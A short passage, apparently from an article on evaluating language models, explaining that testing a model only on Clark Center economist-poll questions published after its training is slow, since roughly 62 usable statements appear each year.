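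The main drawback of testing a model only on questions asked after its training is the wait. Gürdal and Torul's sample contains about 62 usable statements a year, and a researcher needs dozens to measure dissent with any precision. The developer will probably have released a newer model before the Clark Center publishes enough new polls to test the current one properly.
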